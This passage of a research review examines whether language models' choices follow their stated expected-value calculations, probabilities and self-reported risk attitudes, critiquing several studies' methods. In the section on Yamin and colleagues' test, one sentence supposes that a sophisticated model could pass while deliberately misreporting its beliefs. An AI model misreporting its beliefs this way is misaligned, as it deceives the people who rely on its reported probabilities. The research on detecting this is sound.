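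They then trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2 with reinforcement learning, which rewarded reasoning that led to high payoffs. Training brought both models' payoffs closer to those from always pressing the best button, and the share of available buttons that the 2B model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. The paper concludes that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the rates above describe the untrained 27B model. A simpler remedy was to make the 27B model try every button once at the start, after which it performed almost as well as the algorithm. This suggests that it could act on its numbers once none of them was infinite.

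### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues compared many more models, but they scored only the choices. They put three pairs of options to 20 models and 360 people:

| Option A | Option B | Higher expected value | Higher expected utility (√x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | A ($33.00 vs $32.64) | B |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | A ($4,000 vs $3,500) | B |
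| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | B ($0.80 vs $0.70) | B |

Each pair also appeared with losses instead of gains. Ge and colleagues measured the correlation between each model's choices across all versions of the questions and those of *economicus*, their idealized agent that maximizes expected value.

The models fell into two groups. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with those of *economicus* at between 0.86 and 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people. The conversational models did not closely resemble people either, and the closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with people's choices. The order of the options and whether the amounts were gains or losses also strongly influenced the conversational models. When the prompt listed past payoffs instead of stating the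 odds, their choices moved much further from expected value, while those of the leading reasoning models usually moved only moderately.

The table's last column shows that someone with square-root utility takes option B in all three pairs of gains. They match *economicus*'s choice in only one pair, but none of their choices is a mistake.

The framing result has a similar weakness. If a model prefers option A as a gain, Ge and colleagues' measure counts it as consistent only if it prefers option B as a loss. But a risk-averse person might take a certain $3,500 over an 80% chance of winning $5,000, and also accept a certain loss of $3,500 to avoid an 80% chance of losing $5,000. That person would get the lowest possible consistency score. The effect of order is better evidence of unreliable choices, because no attitude to risk depends on which option comes first.

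Comparisons of related models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning separates reasoning models from conversational ones. The standard version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. When Ge and colleagues fitted curves to the choices, DeepSeek's reasoning and conversational models had the same attitude to risk, but the reasoning model's choices were far less random. So conversational models may depart from expected value more because they are inconsistent than because they are cautious. However, the fits for stated odds used four parameters to describe choices on only six basic problems, and Ge and colleagues advise treating them with care.

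Bini and colleagues appear to have found the opposite trend, with more advanced models answering questions about preferences more like humans do. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of six such questions, and the later Claude 3 Opus did so for four.

The two results are compatible, mainly because the studies tested different kinds of models. Bini and colleagues tested 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, none of them reasoning models. Their trend therefore describes progress among conversational models, which Ge and colleagues also found to be far from expected value. Ge and colleagues found some of the same trend, since larger models tended to be more human-like than smaller ones, although the larger models were also closer to *economicus*.

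The studies also define "rational" differently. In one of Bini and colleagues' questions, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the matching question, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first question and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues count only the sure option as rational in both questions. But all the options have the same expected value, so *economicus* would be indifferent and could give the typical human answers without contradicting itself.

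Asking reasoning models Bini and colleagues' questions would test this reconciliation directly. If it is right, mathematical training should reverse the trend, at least on questions where one option has the higher expected value.

### Calculating before or after choosing

Language models write their answers from start to finish, so a calculation that appears after the choice cannot have influenced it. However, if a model does hidden reasoning before its answer, it may have already done the same calculation there.

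*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), an early experiment that put the estimate before the choice, gave GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B the past payoffs of eight slot machines, presented in four fixed pairs. The models then chose between machines from different pairs. One machine, the better of its pair, paid $18 on average, while another, the worse of its pair, paid $21. GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine in only 17% of runs, even though the prompt contained all the payoffs needed to compare them.

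| What the model did before choosing | GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine | Llama-2-70B chose the $21 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 50% |
| Rated its feelings about each machine | 30% | 60% |
| Estimated each machine's expected payoff | 97% | 80% |

The ratings are a useful control because they had the same bias as the choices, which shows that writing something first was not enough to remove the bias. In another version, the prompt added a correct comparison to each past payoff, such as "4 dollars more than" the other machine in the pair. GPT-4 Turbo then chose the $21 machine only 3% of the time. Correct arithmetic improved the choices when it addressed the current decision and made them worse when it drew attention to an old comparison. Each condition had only 30 runs and the models are now very old, but few later studies controlled as clearly for what the model wrote before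 choosing.

Ge and colleagues' prompts asked for the letter of the chosen option "plus" a short or mathematical explanation, without specifying which should come first. Asking for a short explanation moved most models closer to *economicus*. Asking for a mathematical one often moved them part of the way back, especially conversational models. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from *economicus* with either kind of explanation, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed.

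The prompts mentioned the letter first, so a conversational model may have given its choice before calculating anything. This could explain why asking for mathematics made choices less mathematical, since the request would have affected the choice before there was any calculation to guide it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards.

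A similar problem weakens one of Bini and colleagues' results. They gave models a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility and found that it did not reduce biases. But their answer template asked for the choice first, then a confidence level and an explanation of under 50 words. A model that followed the template could not write out the calculation before choosing, so the experiment is weak evidence that calculating doesn't help.

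The template also had each model label its reasoning as intuitive or analytical. Answers labeled analytical were about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. The label may not predict the choice, though, because the model wrote it last and could have based it on the answer it had already given.

### Cautious bids in the St. Petersburg game

A model's choice can also look sensible even when it relates oddly to the model's calculation. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value, because ½ × $2 = $1, ¼ × $4 = $1, and so on without end. The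 expected value is therefore infinite, yet people typically offer only a few dollars to play.

Most models also made small bids. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 bid a finite amount, and the median bid was $10. Risk aversion could explain such small bids, since someone with square-root utility would value the game at $5.83.

Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars (about $1 million) if none landed heads, which gives an expected value of exactly $21. They classified 26 of the 28 models as following the mathematics, which usually meant bidding exactly $21. But the limited game is worse than the original, which pays at least as much for every sequence of tosses. Someone with square-root utility would value the limited game at a cent less than the original. The published medians imply that at least 11 models bid more for the limited game than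 for the original, which no attitude to risk can justify.

The models probably bid the expected value when it was finite and fell back on a modest, conventional amount when it was infinite. A tester who saw only their bids in the original game would have judged them cautious.

Other changes to the game also produced responses unlike those expected of people. When given $10,000 and 100 plays, 13 of the 28 models bid the full $100 per game that they could afford. People are expected to bid moderately more when they have more money, but only five models did so. Huang and colleagues took these expectations from earlier research and did not run the same prompts on people, so the comparison with human behaviour is approximate.

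They also asked models to write down the expected value before bidding. All 28 models had passed a check that they could calculate it, but 23 still made a finite bid in the original game. A finite bid is consistent with the calculation, because a risk-averse player need not bid everything even when the expected value is infinite. Writing the calculation first had more effect when the model could play 100 times, raising the number of models that bid the full $100 from 13 to 22.

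### A direct test on single bets

As of 2026, few studies appear to score whether a model's written calculation matches its choice on ordinary single bets. Huang and colleagues asked models for both a calculation and a decision, but the decision was a bid in an unusual game, and they reported the bids without scoring whether each followed from the model's reasoning. Ge and colleagues used ordinary bets but compared only how often models chose each option, without scoring their explanations.

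Such a test would be cheap. The expected value should favour the P-bet in half of the pairs and the D-bet in the other half. Otherwise, a model that always takes the safer bet could appear to be following its calculations. Each pair should appear under four instructions:

- give only the choice
- calculate, then choose
- choose, then calculate
- calculate, then choose the bet with the higher expected value.

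The last instruction tells the model to choose by expected value, as in Schmied and colleagues' study, so risk aversion cannot explain a departure from that rule. If a model follows the rule when instructed but often takes the safer bet when free to decide, its departures probably reflect a preference. If it departs equally often in both cases, it may be unable to act on its own numbers. Comparing the two sets of choices also helps the tester detect a model that treats small bets as an arithmetic exercise, since its free choices would differ little from its instructed ones.

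Testing 28 pairs with ten samples of each prompt would take 1,120 calls per model, or 280 for each instruction. If all 280 answers under one instruction stated a conclusion and none contradicted its own, the true mismatch rate could still be about 1%.

Some pairs of options should have awkward numbers, such as a 37% chance of $18.40, to make arithmetic mistakes more likely. If a model's choices follow its wrong totals, its written calculations predict those choices better than the true expected values do. Current models will rarely make such mistakes, though, and even a perfect match between calculations and choices would not show that the calculations caused the choices.

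## Checking whether reported probabilities predict decisions

Bets with stated odds are convenient for tests, but most decisions come without odds. A model that advises a company on whether to pursue a sales lead has to estimate how likely the customer is to buy. Its advice may not be based on the probability it reports, because it could arrive at the two in quite different ways. But if it reports a 60% chance, the user will probably assume that the advice is based on that figure.

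An odd decision could come from the model's beliefs or its preferences, and collecting more decisions does little to separate the two. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated choosers whose beliefs and utilities were both unknown, and realistic numbers of decisions barely narrowed the estimates of either. Including some choices with stated odds, which should in principle reveal the utilities, narrowed the utility estimates by less than 1% for the same total number of choices. It is therefore better to ask the model for the probability directly, then check whether it fits the decisions.

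### Asking for the probability and the decision separately

Yamin and colleagues developed such a check and applied it to medical diagnosis. They gave a model a short description of a patient, such as an age group and a few heart readings, and asked for the probability that the patient had structural heart disease. In a separate call with the same description, they asked whether the model could make a diagnosis and which one it would give if it had to. The possible decisions were ill, healthy, or defer. The researchers knew whether each patient was actually ill but left this out of the description.

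Their other tasks concerned diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They used 200 cases for each task, with five repetitions, and tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings.

### The decision should add no information about the outcome

If a model acts on the probability it reports, that probability should reflect all the information about the outcome that the model uses to decide. For example, in a diagnosis task, once the tester knows the reported probability, learning the model's decision should not help to predict who is ill.

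Suppose a model reports a probability of 30% for 200 patients and diagnoses half of them as ill.

| Patients with a reported probability of 30% | Actually ill, if the model passes | Actually ill, if the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 diagnosed as ill | 30 | 45 |
| 100 diagnosed as healthy | 30 | 15 |

In the failing case, the model reports the same probability for every patient, but its decisions still partly separate the ill patients from the healthy ones. Its decisions must therefore reflect information that its reported probabilities leave out.

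No attitude to risk can explain this failure. A model that gives more weight to avoiding missed diseases than to avoiding false alarms will diagnose at a lower probability than a model that does the opposite. But either model would treat all 200 patients alike, apart from random variation, because they all have the same probability of being ill. The tester therefore doesn't need to know how the model weighs the two kinds of error. Yamin and colleagues prove this for any agent that approximately maximizes expected utility, and show that it also holds under prospect theory, in which people can distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses.

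The reported probability doesn't have to be accurate. If 50 patients in each group of 100 were ill, 30% would be far too low, but the model would still pass.

The test's one assumption about utility is that it depends only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill. A doctor might reasonably treat a younger patient at a lower probability of illness because more years of life are at stake. If a model did this, and its reports did not fully reflect how age affects the risk, it could fail the test even though it acted on the probabilities it reported. Yamin and colleagues accept this limitation because, if utility could depend on every detail of the patient, some utility function would justify any set of decisions.

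Random variation in the reports can also cause a failure. Suppose a model believes the probability of illness is 20% for some patients and 40% for others, but its reports vary by ten points in either direction. Some patients from each group will then receive a report of 30%. Those from the 40% group are more likely to be ill and more likely to get a diagnosis, so the decisions add information about who is ill, even though a single belief guides both answers. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the reports did vary this much, with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. Averaging several reports for each case would reduce the problem.

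### Choices should shift as the probability rises

A model that reported random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the previous test, so Yamin and colleagues also require choices to shift steadily in one direction as the reported probability rises.

With only two possible decisions, the share of patients diagnosed as ill should keep rising. Deferral complicates this, because a model may defer most often at middling probabilities. To deal with this, the test gives each decision *a* a weight,

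*d*(*a*) = *u*(*a*, ill) − *u*(*a*, healthy),

which measures how much more valuable the decision is when the patient is ill. At a probability *p* of illness, the expected utility of the decision is *u*(*a*, healthy) + *p* × *d*(*a*). A rise in *p* therefore does most for the decisions with the largest weights, and the average weight of the model's decisions should never fall.

Suppose "healthy" has a weight of 0, "defer" 0.5 and "ill" 1.

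| Reported probability | Healthy | Defer | Ill | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.125 |
| 30% | 50% | 35% | 15% | 0.325 |
| 50% | 25% | 35% | 40% | 0.575 |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | 70% | 0.775 |

Deferrals rise and then fall, but the average weight increases by at least 0.20 at every step, so the model passes.

The tester doesn't have to know the weights, because a computer can search for the ones that make the smallest step as large as possible. The size of that step is the model's score. For this table, the search would find the weights above and give a score of 0.20. A negative score means that no utilities could make the choices shift steadily. Because the search allows any utilities, a model that diagnosed illness less often as its reported probability rose would also pass, so the direction is worth checking by eye.

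If a model passes both tests, its decisions match those of some agent that acts on the reported probabilities, but this does not prove that the model holds those beliefs. Yamin and colleagues say that a pass is like failing to disprove the report, and that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting.

### Results by model

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test because the decisions always added some information about who was ill. To see how much, Yamin and colleagues predicted illness from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together, and measured the reduction in mean squared error. In the failing example above, the error would drop by 11%, from 0.21 to about 0.19.

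| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the decision | Average score for shifting choices | Tasks with a clearly positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 | 2 of 4 |

Llama's decisions contained the most unreported information. It was also the only model with a clearly negative score on any task (fever). Yet its average score for shifting choices was the second highest. Both tests are therefore necessary, because a model's choices can follow its reported probability while also reflecting information that the probability leaves out.

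Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is true on average but not for heart disease, where adding the decision reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 at high reasoning and by 22% for DeepSeek-R1.

They also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If half of a group of patients have high blood pressure, and the risk of disease is 40% for them and 10% for the rest, the overall risk must be 25%. The models often broke this rule by a wide margin, and no model consistently followed it best. A model that reported 35% for the whole group would be making a mistake about probability, but its decisions could still match that 35%.

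### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder handle noisy reports by treating every answer as an imperfect reading of an underlying degree of belief. They then ask whether a single degree of belief for each case can predict all of a model's answers about that case.

They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models decided whether to screen patients for chronic kidney disease, judged from transcripts of the party game Werewolf whether a particular player was a werewolf, and predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

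Three of the 16 questions about each case asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 came in matched sets of three, such as:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%
- decide whether to accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise
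- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as a false alarm.

A risk-neutral agent would switch from "no" to "yes" at 20% in all three, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that the chance of a "yes" rises with the degree of belief *z* along an S-shaped curve,

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*),

where logit(*z*) is the natural logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*) and β is positive. They fitted a curve for each question on one set of cases. On new cases, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the same in reverse.

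For highly capable models, the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy broadly rose with a model's score on a general capability index. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder left a domain or a way of asking out of the fitting. The numerical probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance they got from using all the other answers. Users of these models can therefore learn most of what there is to know about the underlying belief by asking for one probability.

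Smolin and Wilder also applied Yamin and colleagues' first test to the inferred beliefs and found only small failures in capable models. This suggests that noise in the reported probabilities may explain some of the failures in the medical study. However, the medical study used different models and tasks, and Smolin and Wilder inferred the beliefs partly from the same decisions they then tested, which may have made the test easier to pass.

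### One belief on different scales

The opening section described a model that assigns an event a 60% probability but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which would break even at a probability of one third. Smolin and Wilder argue that such answers can come from a single belief that the model expresses on different scales.

Suppose a model is equally likely to accept or refuse the 2:1 bet when its degree of belief is 65%. With β = 2 in the formula above, it accepts the bet 5% of the time at a belief of 30%, 39% of the time at 60%, and 96% of the time at 90%. Its bets follow its belief closely, so anyone who knows the curve can predict them. The answers seem contradictory only if we expect the model to switch from refusing to accepting at a belief of one third.

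Smolin and Wilder found this pattern mostly in weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to say "yes" when the question was posed as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra switched answers close to the instructed probabilities however they asked the question. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B switched further from those probabilities.

This explains how a model can be predictable without being consistent, but predictability is a fairly low standard. A user who sees "60%" cannot work out what the model will do without first learning where it switches. Risk aversion could justify a higher switching point for bets, a possibility that Smolin and Wilder leave open. It can't justify ignoring an explicit instruction to screen at 20%. (Comparing the costs a model states with the costs its decisions imply is a related way to check its explanations.)

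Separate calls also have the drawback that the model's belief can change between them. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, then collected five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A report and a decision from separate calls may therefore conflict because the model reasoned its way to a different belief in each call.

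To learn about the belief behind a particular decision, a tester can let the model finish its reasoning, make two copies of the conversation, and ask for the probability in one and the decision in the other. Both answers then follow the same reasoning, but neither can influence the other. This works only if the tester can see the reasoning and send it back to the model.

### Sensible decisions from overconfident estimates

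A model may act on its reported probability even when that probability is badly wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of contracts to write short Python programs. A model earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. In each reply, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined the contract. The models could solve only half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would have earned nothing on average. The researchers turned reasoning off so that the models could not solve a task before estimating their chances.

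Every model overestimated its chances, even after repeated failures, but its decisions closely followed its estimates. For each model, Barkan and colleagues found a cutoff for these estimates that correctly predicted nearly all of its decisions, though the cutoff could vary with the model's winnings so far. Experience helped some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although its estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profits stayed near zero.

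The cutoffs also imply a utility function. Suppose a model with no winnings accepts contracts only when its estimate is above 70%. At exactly 70% it should be indifferent, so

0.7 × *u*($1) + 0.3 × *u*(−$1) = *u*($0).

If *u*($0) is 0 and *u*($1) is 1, then *u*(−$1) is about −2.33, so the model weights losing a dollar about 2.33 times as heavily as winning one. All the models appeared risk-averse by this measure, but this may be due to the instructions, which told them to decline any contract they were not confident of completing.

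Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational, given their estimates, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Each model wrote its estimate just before its decision, so the model could have matched the decision to the number. A cutoff can also seem accurate when a model accepts almost everything. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, a rule that always predicts "accept" will be right 95% of the time.

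Barkan and colleagues also cite the fact that every model's utility rose with its winnings, but their method guarantees this. If *p* is the cutoff at winnings of *w*, the indifference condition rearranges to

*p* × [*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*)] = (1 − *p*) × [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)].

If one extra dollar adds utility, the next must too, for any cutoff between 0 and 100%. The study is better evidence that the models were overconfident than that they used their estimates rationally.

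### Accurate beliefs and poor play

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a much larger gap between beliefs and decisions. In their simplest game, the model and an opponent simultaneously choose action A or B in each round. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds.

Suppose the opponent plays A 70% of the time and the model's payoffs are as follows.

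| Model's action | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4 |

The model should always play B. If it correctly estimates the 70% but plays A 60% of the time, it will average only 3.68.

Sobotka and colleagues measured the beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in two ways. They asked each model for the opponent's probabilities, and they trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate those probabilities from the model's internal activity. In about 95% of games, the best action according to the probe's estimate would have earned more on average than the model's own play. The models also did not make full use of the probabilities they reported.

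The 95% figure gives little information about the size of the gap, because a model that plays the worse action even occasionally will earn slightly less than the best response. Llama's play achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, which is more informative. The results for reported probabilities are also more relevant here than those from the probe. Sobotka and colleagues trained the probe on the correct answers, so it may detect information that the model never uses.

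The models also favoured the letter A. When A was the better action, they often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was better, the probabilities they gave B were much lower and varied widely. Swapping the labels showed that the models favoured the letter itself and not whichever action came first. Stating the probe's estimate in the prompt reduced this bias somewhat but did not consistently improve the payoffs.

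### Why the results differ

| Study | Probability and decision | Reasoning before the decision | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues | Separate calls | Hidden, in some models | Some fixed utilities explain the decisions | Mostly small failures in stronger models |
| Smolin and Wilder | Separate questions | Written | One belief predicts the answers | Strong models do well |
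| Barkan and colleagues | Same reply | None | A cutoff predicts the decisions | Decisions follow the estimates |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Separate questions | None | The highest expected payoff | Large failures |

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies use different standards. A model that accepts contracts only when their chance of success is above 70% follows a cutoff perfectly, but it doesn't maximize its expected profit, because it turns down contracts with a 60% chance. It would meet Barkan and colleagues' standard but not the stricter one that Sobotka and colleagues used. The stricter standard is reasonable for the games, because the prompt specified that the players wanted as many points as possible.

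The lenient standards can also hide a bias. In Smolin and Wilder's published prompts, option A was always the "yes" answer to a decision. A preference for the letter A would lower the belief at which a model switched to "yes", and the fitted curve would shift to match. Swapping the options in half of the calls would have revealed this preference.

Helzner suggests measuring consistency by degree instead of as pass or fail. He assumes that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e*^(α × expected utility), where α measures how sensitive the chooser is to expected utility. (This α is unrelated to the one in Smolin and Wilder's formula.) If two options differ in expected utility by 0.2, a chooser with α = 0 picks the better one half the time, and a chooser with α = 10 picks it 88% of the time. The estimate of α depends on the assumed formula and on the set of decisions, so it can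 be used to compare language models on one task but not across different studies.

The tasks also required different amounts of calculation. A model told to screen at 20% only has to compare two numbers, but a model in the matrix game has to combine its estimate with four payoffs to play well. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every answer, whereas Sobotka and colleagues' prompt allowed only a letter in reply. The models in the games may therefore have predicted the opponent's likely move but had no room to work out the best response.

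Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models were more consistent, and Llama 4 Scout had the largest average failures in Yamin and colleagues' first test. Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini, and the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. This fits the idea that calculation was the obstacle, since a third action makes the best response harder to work out. But stronger models don't necessarily give accurate probabilities. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could solve, although successive Claude models did improve.

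Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving several models the same matrix games and varying whether the models may write a calculation before choosing. They should randomize the action labels, include games with two and three actions, and ask in separate calls for the probabilities the models assign to the opponent's actions. If writing the calculation closes most of the gap, the models were using their beliefs but could not do the arithmetic in a single step. If the gap remains when the arithmetic is correct, the models are not acting on the probabilities they report.

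## Comparing self-described risk attitudes with advice and action

A developer can give a model a risk questionnaire or a set of small bets in a few minutes, but watching it handle hundreds of realistic decisions takes much longer. The quick tests are worth running if they predict the model's advice and actions, though results from one kind of question are often poor predictors of results from another.

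### Predicting advice on real dilemmas

Fish and colleagues collected 508 dilemmas from 254 people, who each described two risky decisions from their own lives. One person wanted to retrain for a new career but worried about wasting money they shared with their partner.

Every model answered each dilemma three times. Another model acted as judge, comparing the answers in pairs and deciding which gave the riskier advice, and the researchers turned these verdicts into a score for each model. GPT-4.1 gave the riskiest advice, scoring 0.65, and GPT-5.6 Sol the most cautious, scoring −0.74. With a gap that size, the judge would pick GPT-4.1's advice as riskier about 80% of the time, leaving ties aside. The judge gave exactly the same verdict as the dilemma's author on 66% of test pairs, compared with 39% for random guessing.

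The models also rated two ready-made answers to each dilemma, a risky one from Grok 4.20 and a cautious one from GPT-5.6 Terra. These ratings showed which kind of advice a model preferred.

The researchers then checked whether quicker tests predicted either result. In their main questionnaire, DOSPERT, the subject rates from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as taking a skydiving class. A second questionnaire had 53 questions. The small lotteries offered a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10, and the large ones went up to a 1% chance of $1 billion.

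Of the 54 models, 29 qualified for the analysis. The others scored below 95% on a test of economic reasoning or gave answers that varied too much between calls, so the findings apply to fairly capable and consistent models. Among these 29, the questionnaires predicted both how risky a model's advice was and which advice it preferred, while the lotteries predicted neither.

Of the 547 participants, 254 rated answers to dilemmas they had written, and the other 293 wrote answers to other people's dilemmas. DOSPERT scores predicted which answers people preferred, but not how risky their own advice was. Choices in the small lotteries again predicted neither.

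The link between DOSPERT and preferred advice was stronger in models than in people. On a scale from −2 to 2, each extra point on the questionnaire was associated with a 0.53-point stronger preference for the risky answer among models and a 0.17-point stronger preference among people. DOSPERT explained 28% of the variation among models and under 2% among people. Noise in the ratings accounts for part of this gap in explained variation, because each model rated 508 pairs of answers and each person rated only two. Such noise is less likely to explain the models' steeper slope, because it would not flatten the slope for people.

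### How much the questionnaire result is worth

The effect on recommendations was small. Fish and colleagues classified each answer as recommending the riskier or the safer option, and found that an extra DOSPERT point raised the chance of a risky recommendation by about 5 percentage points. The highest- and lowest-scoring models on the questionnaire were 1.28 points apart, which corresponds to a difference of only 6.5 percentage points in that chance.

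Much of the evidence also comes from one company's models. In the published scores, DOSPERT correlates at about 0.40 with the riskiness of a model's written advice and 0.53 with its preference for risky answers. The seven Claude models scored fairly high on all three measures, and leaving them out lowers both correlations to about 0.21. With 22 models left, a correlation that small could easily be chance. Models from the same company share data and training methods, so the 29 models count as far fewer independent subjects.

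The researchers later tried to predict the behaviour of seven newer models. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed the entry checks. The other five, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, loosely followed the original trend line. This is encouraging for anyone comparing new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it is weak evidence about a model from an unfamiliar company.

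The link also grew stronger as models did more reasoning. At the lowest reasoning settings, DOSPERT did not clearly predict how risky a model's written advice was. A tester should therefore give the questionnaire and collect the advice at the reasoning setting users will have.

### Why the lotteries failed

Models often treated the small lotteries as arithmetic problems and chose the option with the higher expected value. Fourteen of the 29 models received the same score, −0.017, which is what an agent that always maximizes expected value would get. This score probably differs from zero because the sure amounts were in whole dollars, which allowed ties. A model that chooses a sure $5 over a 50% chance of $10 looks slightly cautious, even though the two have equal expected value. The models' scores varied only a tenth as much as people's, so they were unlikely to predict anything.

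With stakes raised to at least $1,000, the models' average valuations ranged from 5% to 51% below the lotteries' expected value. These differences still did not predict the models' advice, so a lack of variation can't be the whole explanation.

The difference between advising someone and deciding for oneself also can't explain why the questionnaire predicted advice on the dilemmas better than the lottery prompts did. The lottery prompts asked for advice, as the dilemmas did, whereas the questionnaire asked about the model's own preferences. A likelier reason is that a lottery states its odds and payoffs, while a career change has uncertain odds and consequences that are hard to value.

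| Model | DOSPERT (1 to 7) | Value of large lotteries, relative to expected value | Riskiness of written advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.34 | −13% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.08 | −43% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.93 | −51% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.54 | −39% | −0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.46 | −40% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.37 | −6% | −0.68 |

Most Claude models reported a high willingness to take risks on the DOSPERT questionnaire but were cautious in the large lotteries. Claude Opus 5 rated whitewater rafting at high water 5 out of 7. But it recommended a sure $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, which has an expected value of $100,000, because the user could take the gamble only once. GPT-5.4 mini did the opposite, with a low DOSPERT score and lottery choices close to risk neutrality. Its advice was among the most cautious. GPT-4.1 scored below average on the questionnaire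 but gave the riskiest advice, which is another reason not to rely on the questionnaire.

Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude's questionnaire answers reflect openness to new experiences and its lottery answers reflect caution about money. This explanation fits the rafting example, but the two sets of answers differed in the same way when they used only DOSPERT's financial questions. How a question describes the risk may therefore matter as much as whether it involves money.

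### General principles and particular cases

A model might also state a principle about risk without mentioning itself. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) tested whether models followed the general principles they endorsed. It asked models each general question in 11 wordings, then gave them concrete scenarios with two options, one of which followed the principle.

The researchers mainly measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle in general and how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. If a model endorses the principle in 9 of 11 wordings and follows it in 5 of 10 scenarios, the difference is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Across six general questions and 39 scenarios about risk, the average difference was 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1's difference reached the maximum of 1 on one of the six questions. The researchers left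 out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which usually stayed neutral on the general questions.

Some of the changes to the scenarios should not have affected the choice. In one case, the options were a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $100, and a second version added that most players had recently chosen the gamble. The odds were already known, so other players' choices gave no new information about the gamble.

Other changes gave the model a good reason to choose differently. Someone who generally avoids risk can still accept a gamble when the odds are good enough. In a moral example, GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, but would not swerve a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, although a person could reasonably hold both views. Their results are good evidence that a model's general statements are a poor guide to its particular decisions,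 but the models contradicted themselves less often than the size of the gap suggests.

How well a model's actions match its stated values can also depend on the country in which a scenario is set. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that models stated with the actions they picked in scenarios from 12 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement between GPT-4o-mini's stated values and its actions was 0.67 in scenarios set in the United States and 0.47 in those set in the Philippines.

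### From choice tests to strategic play

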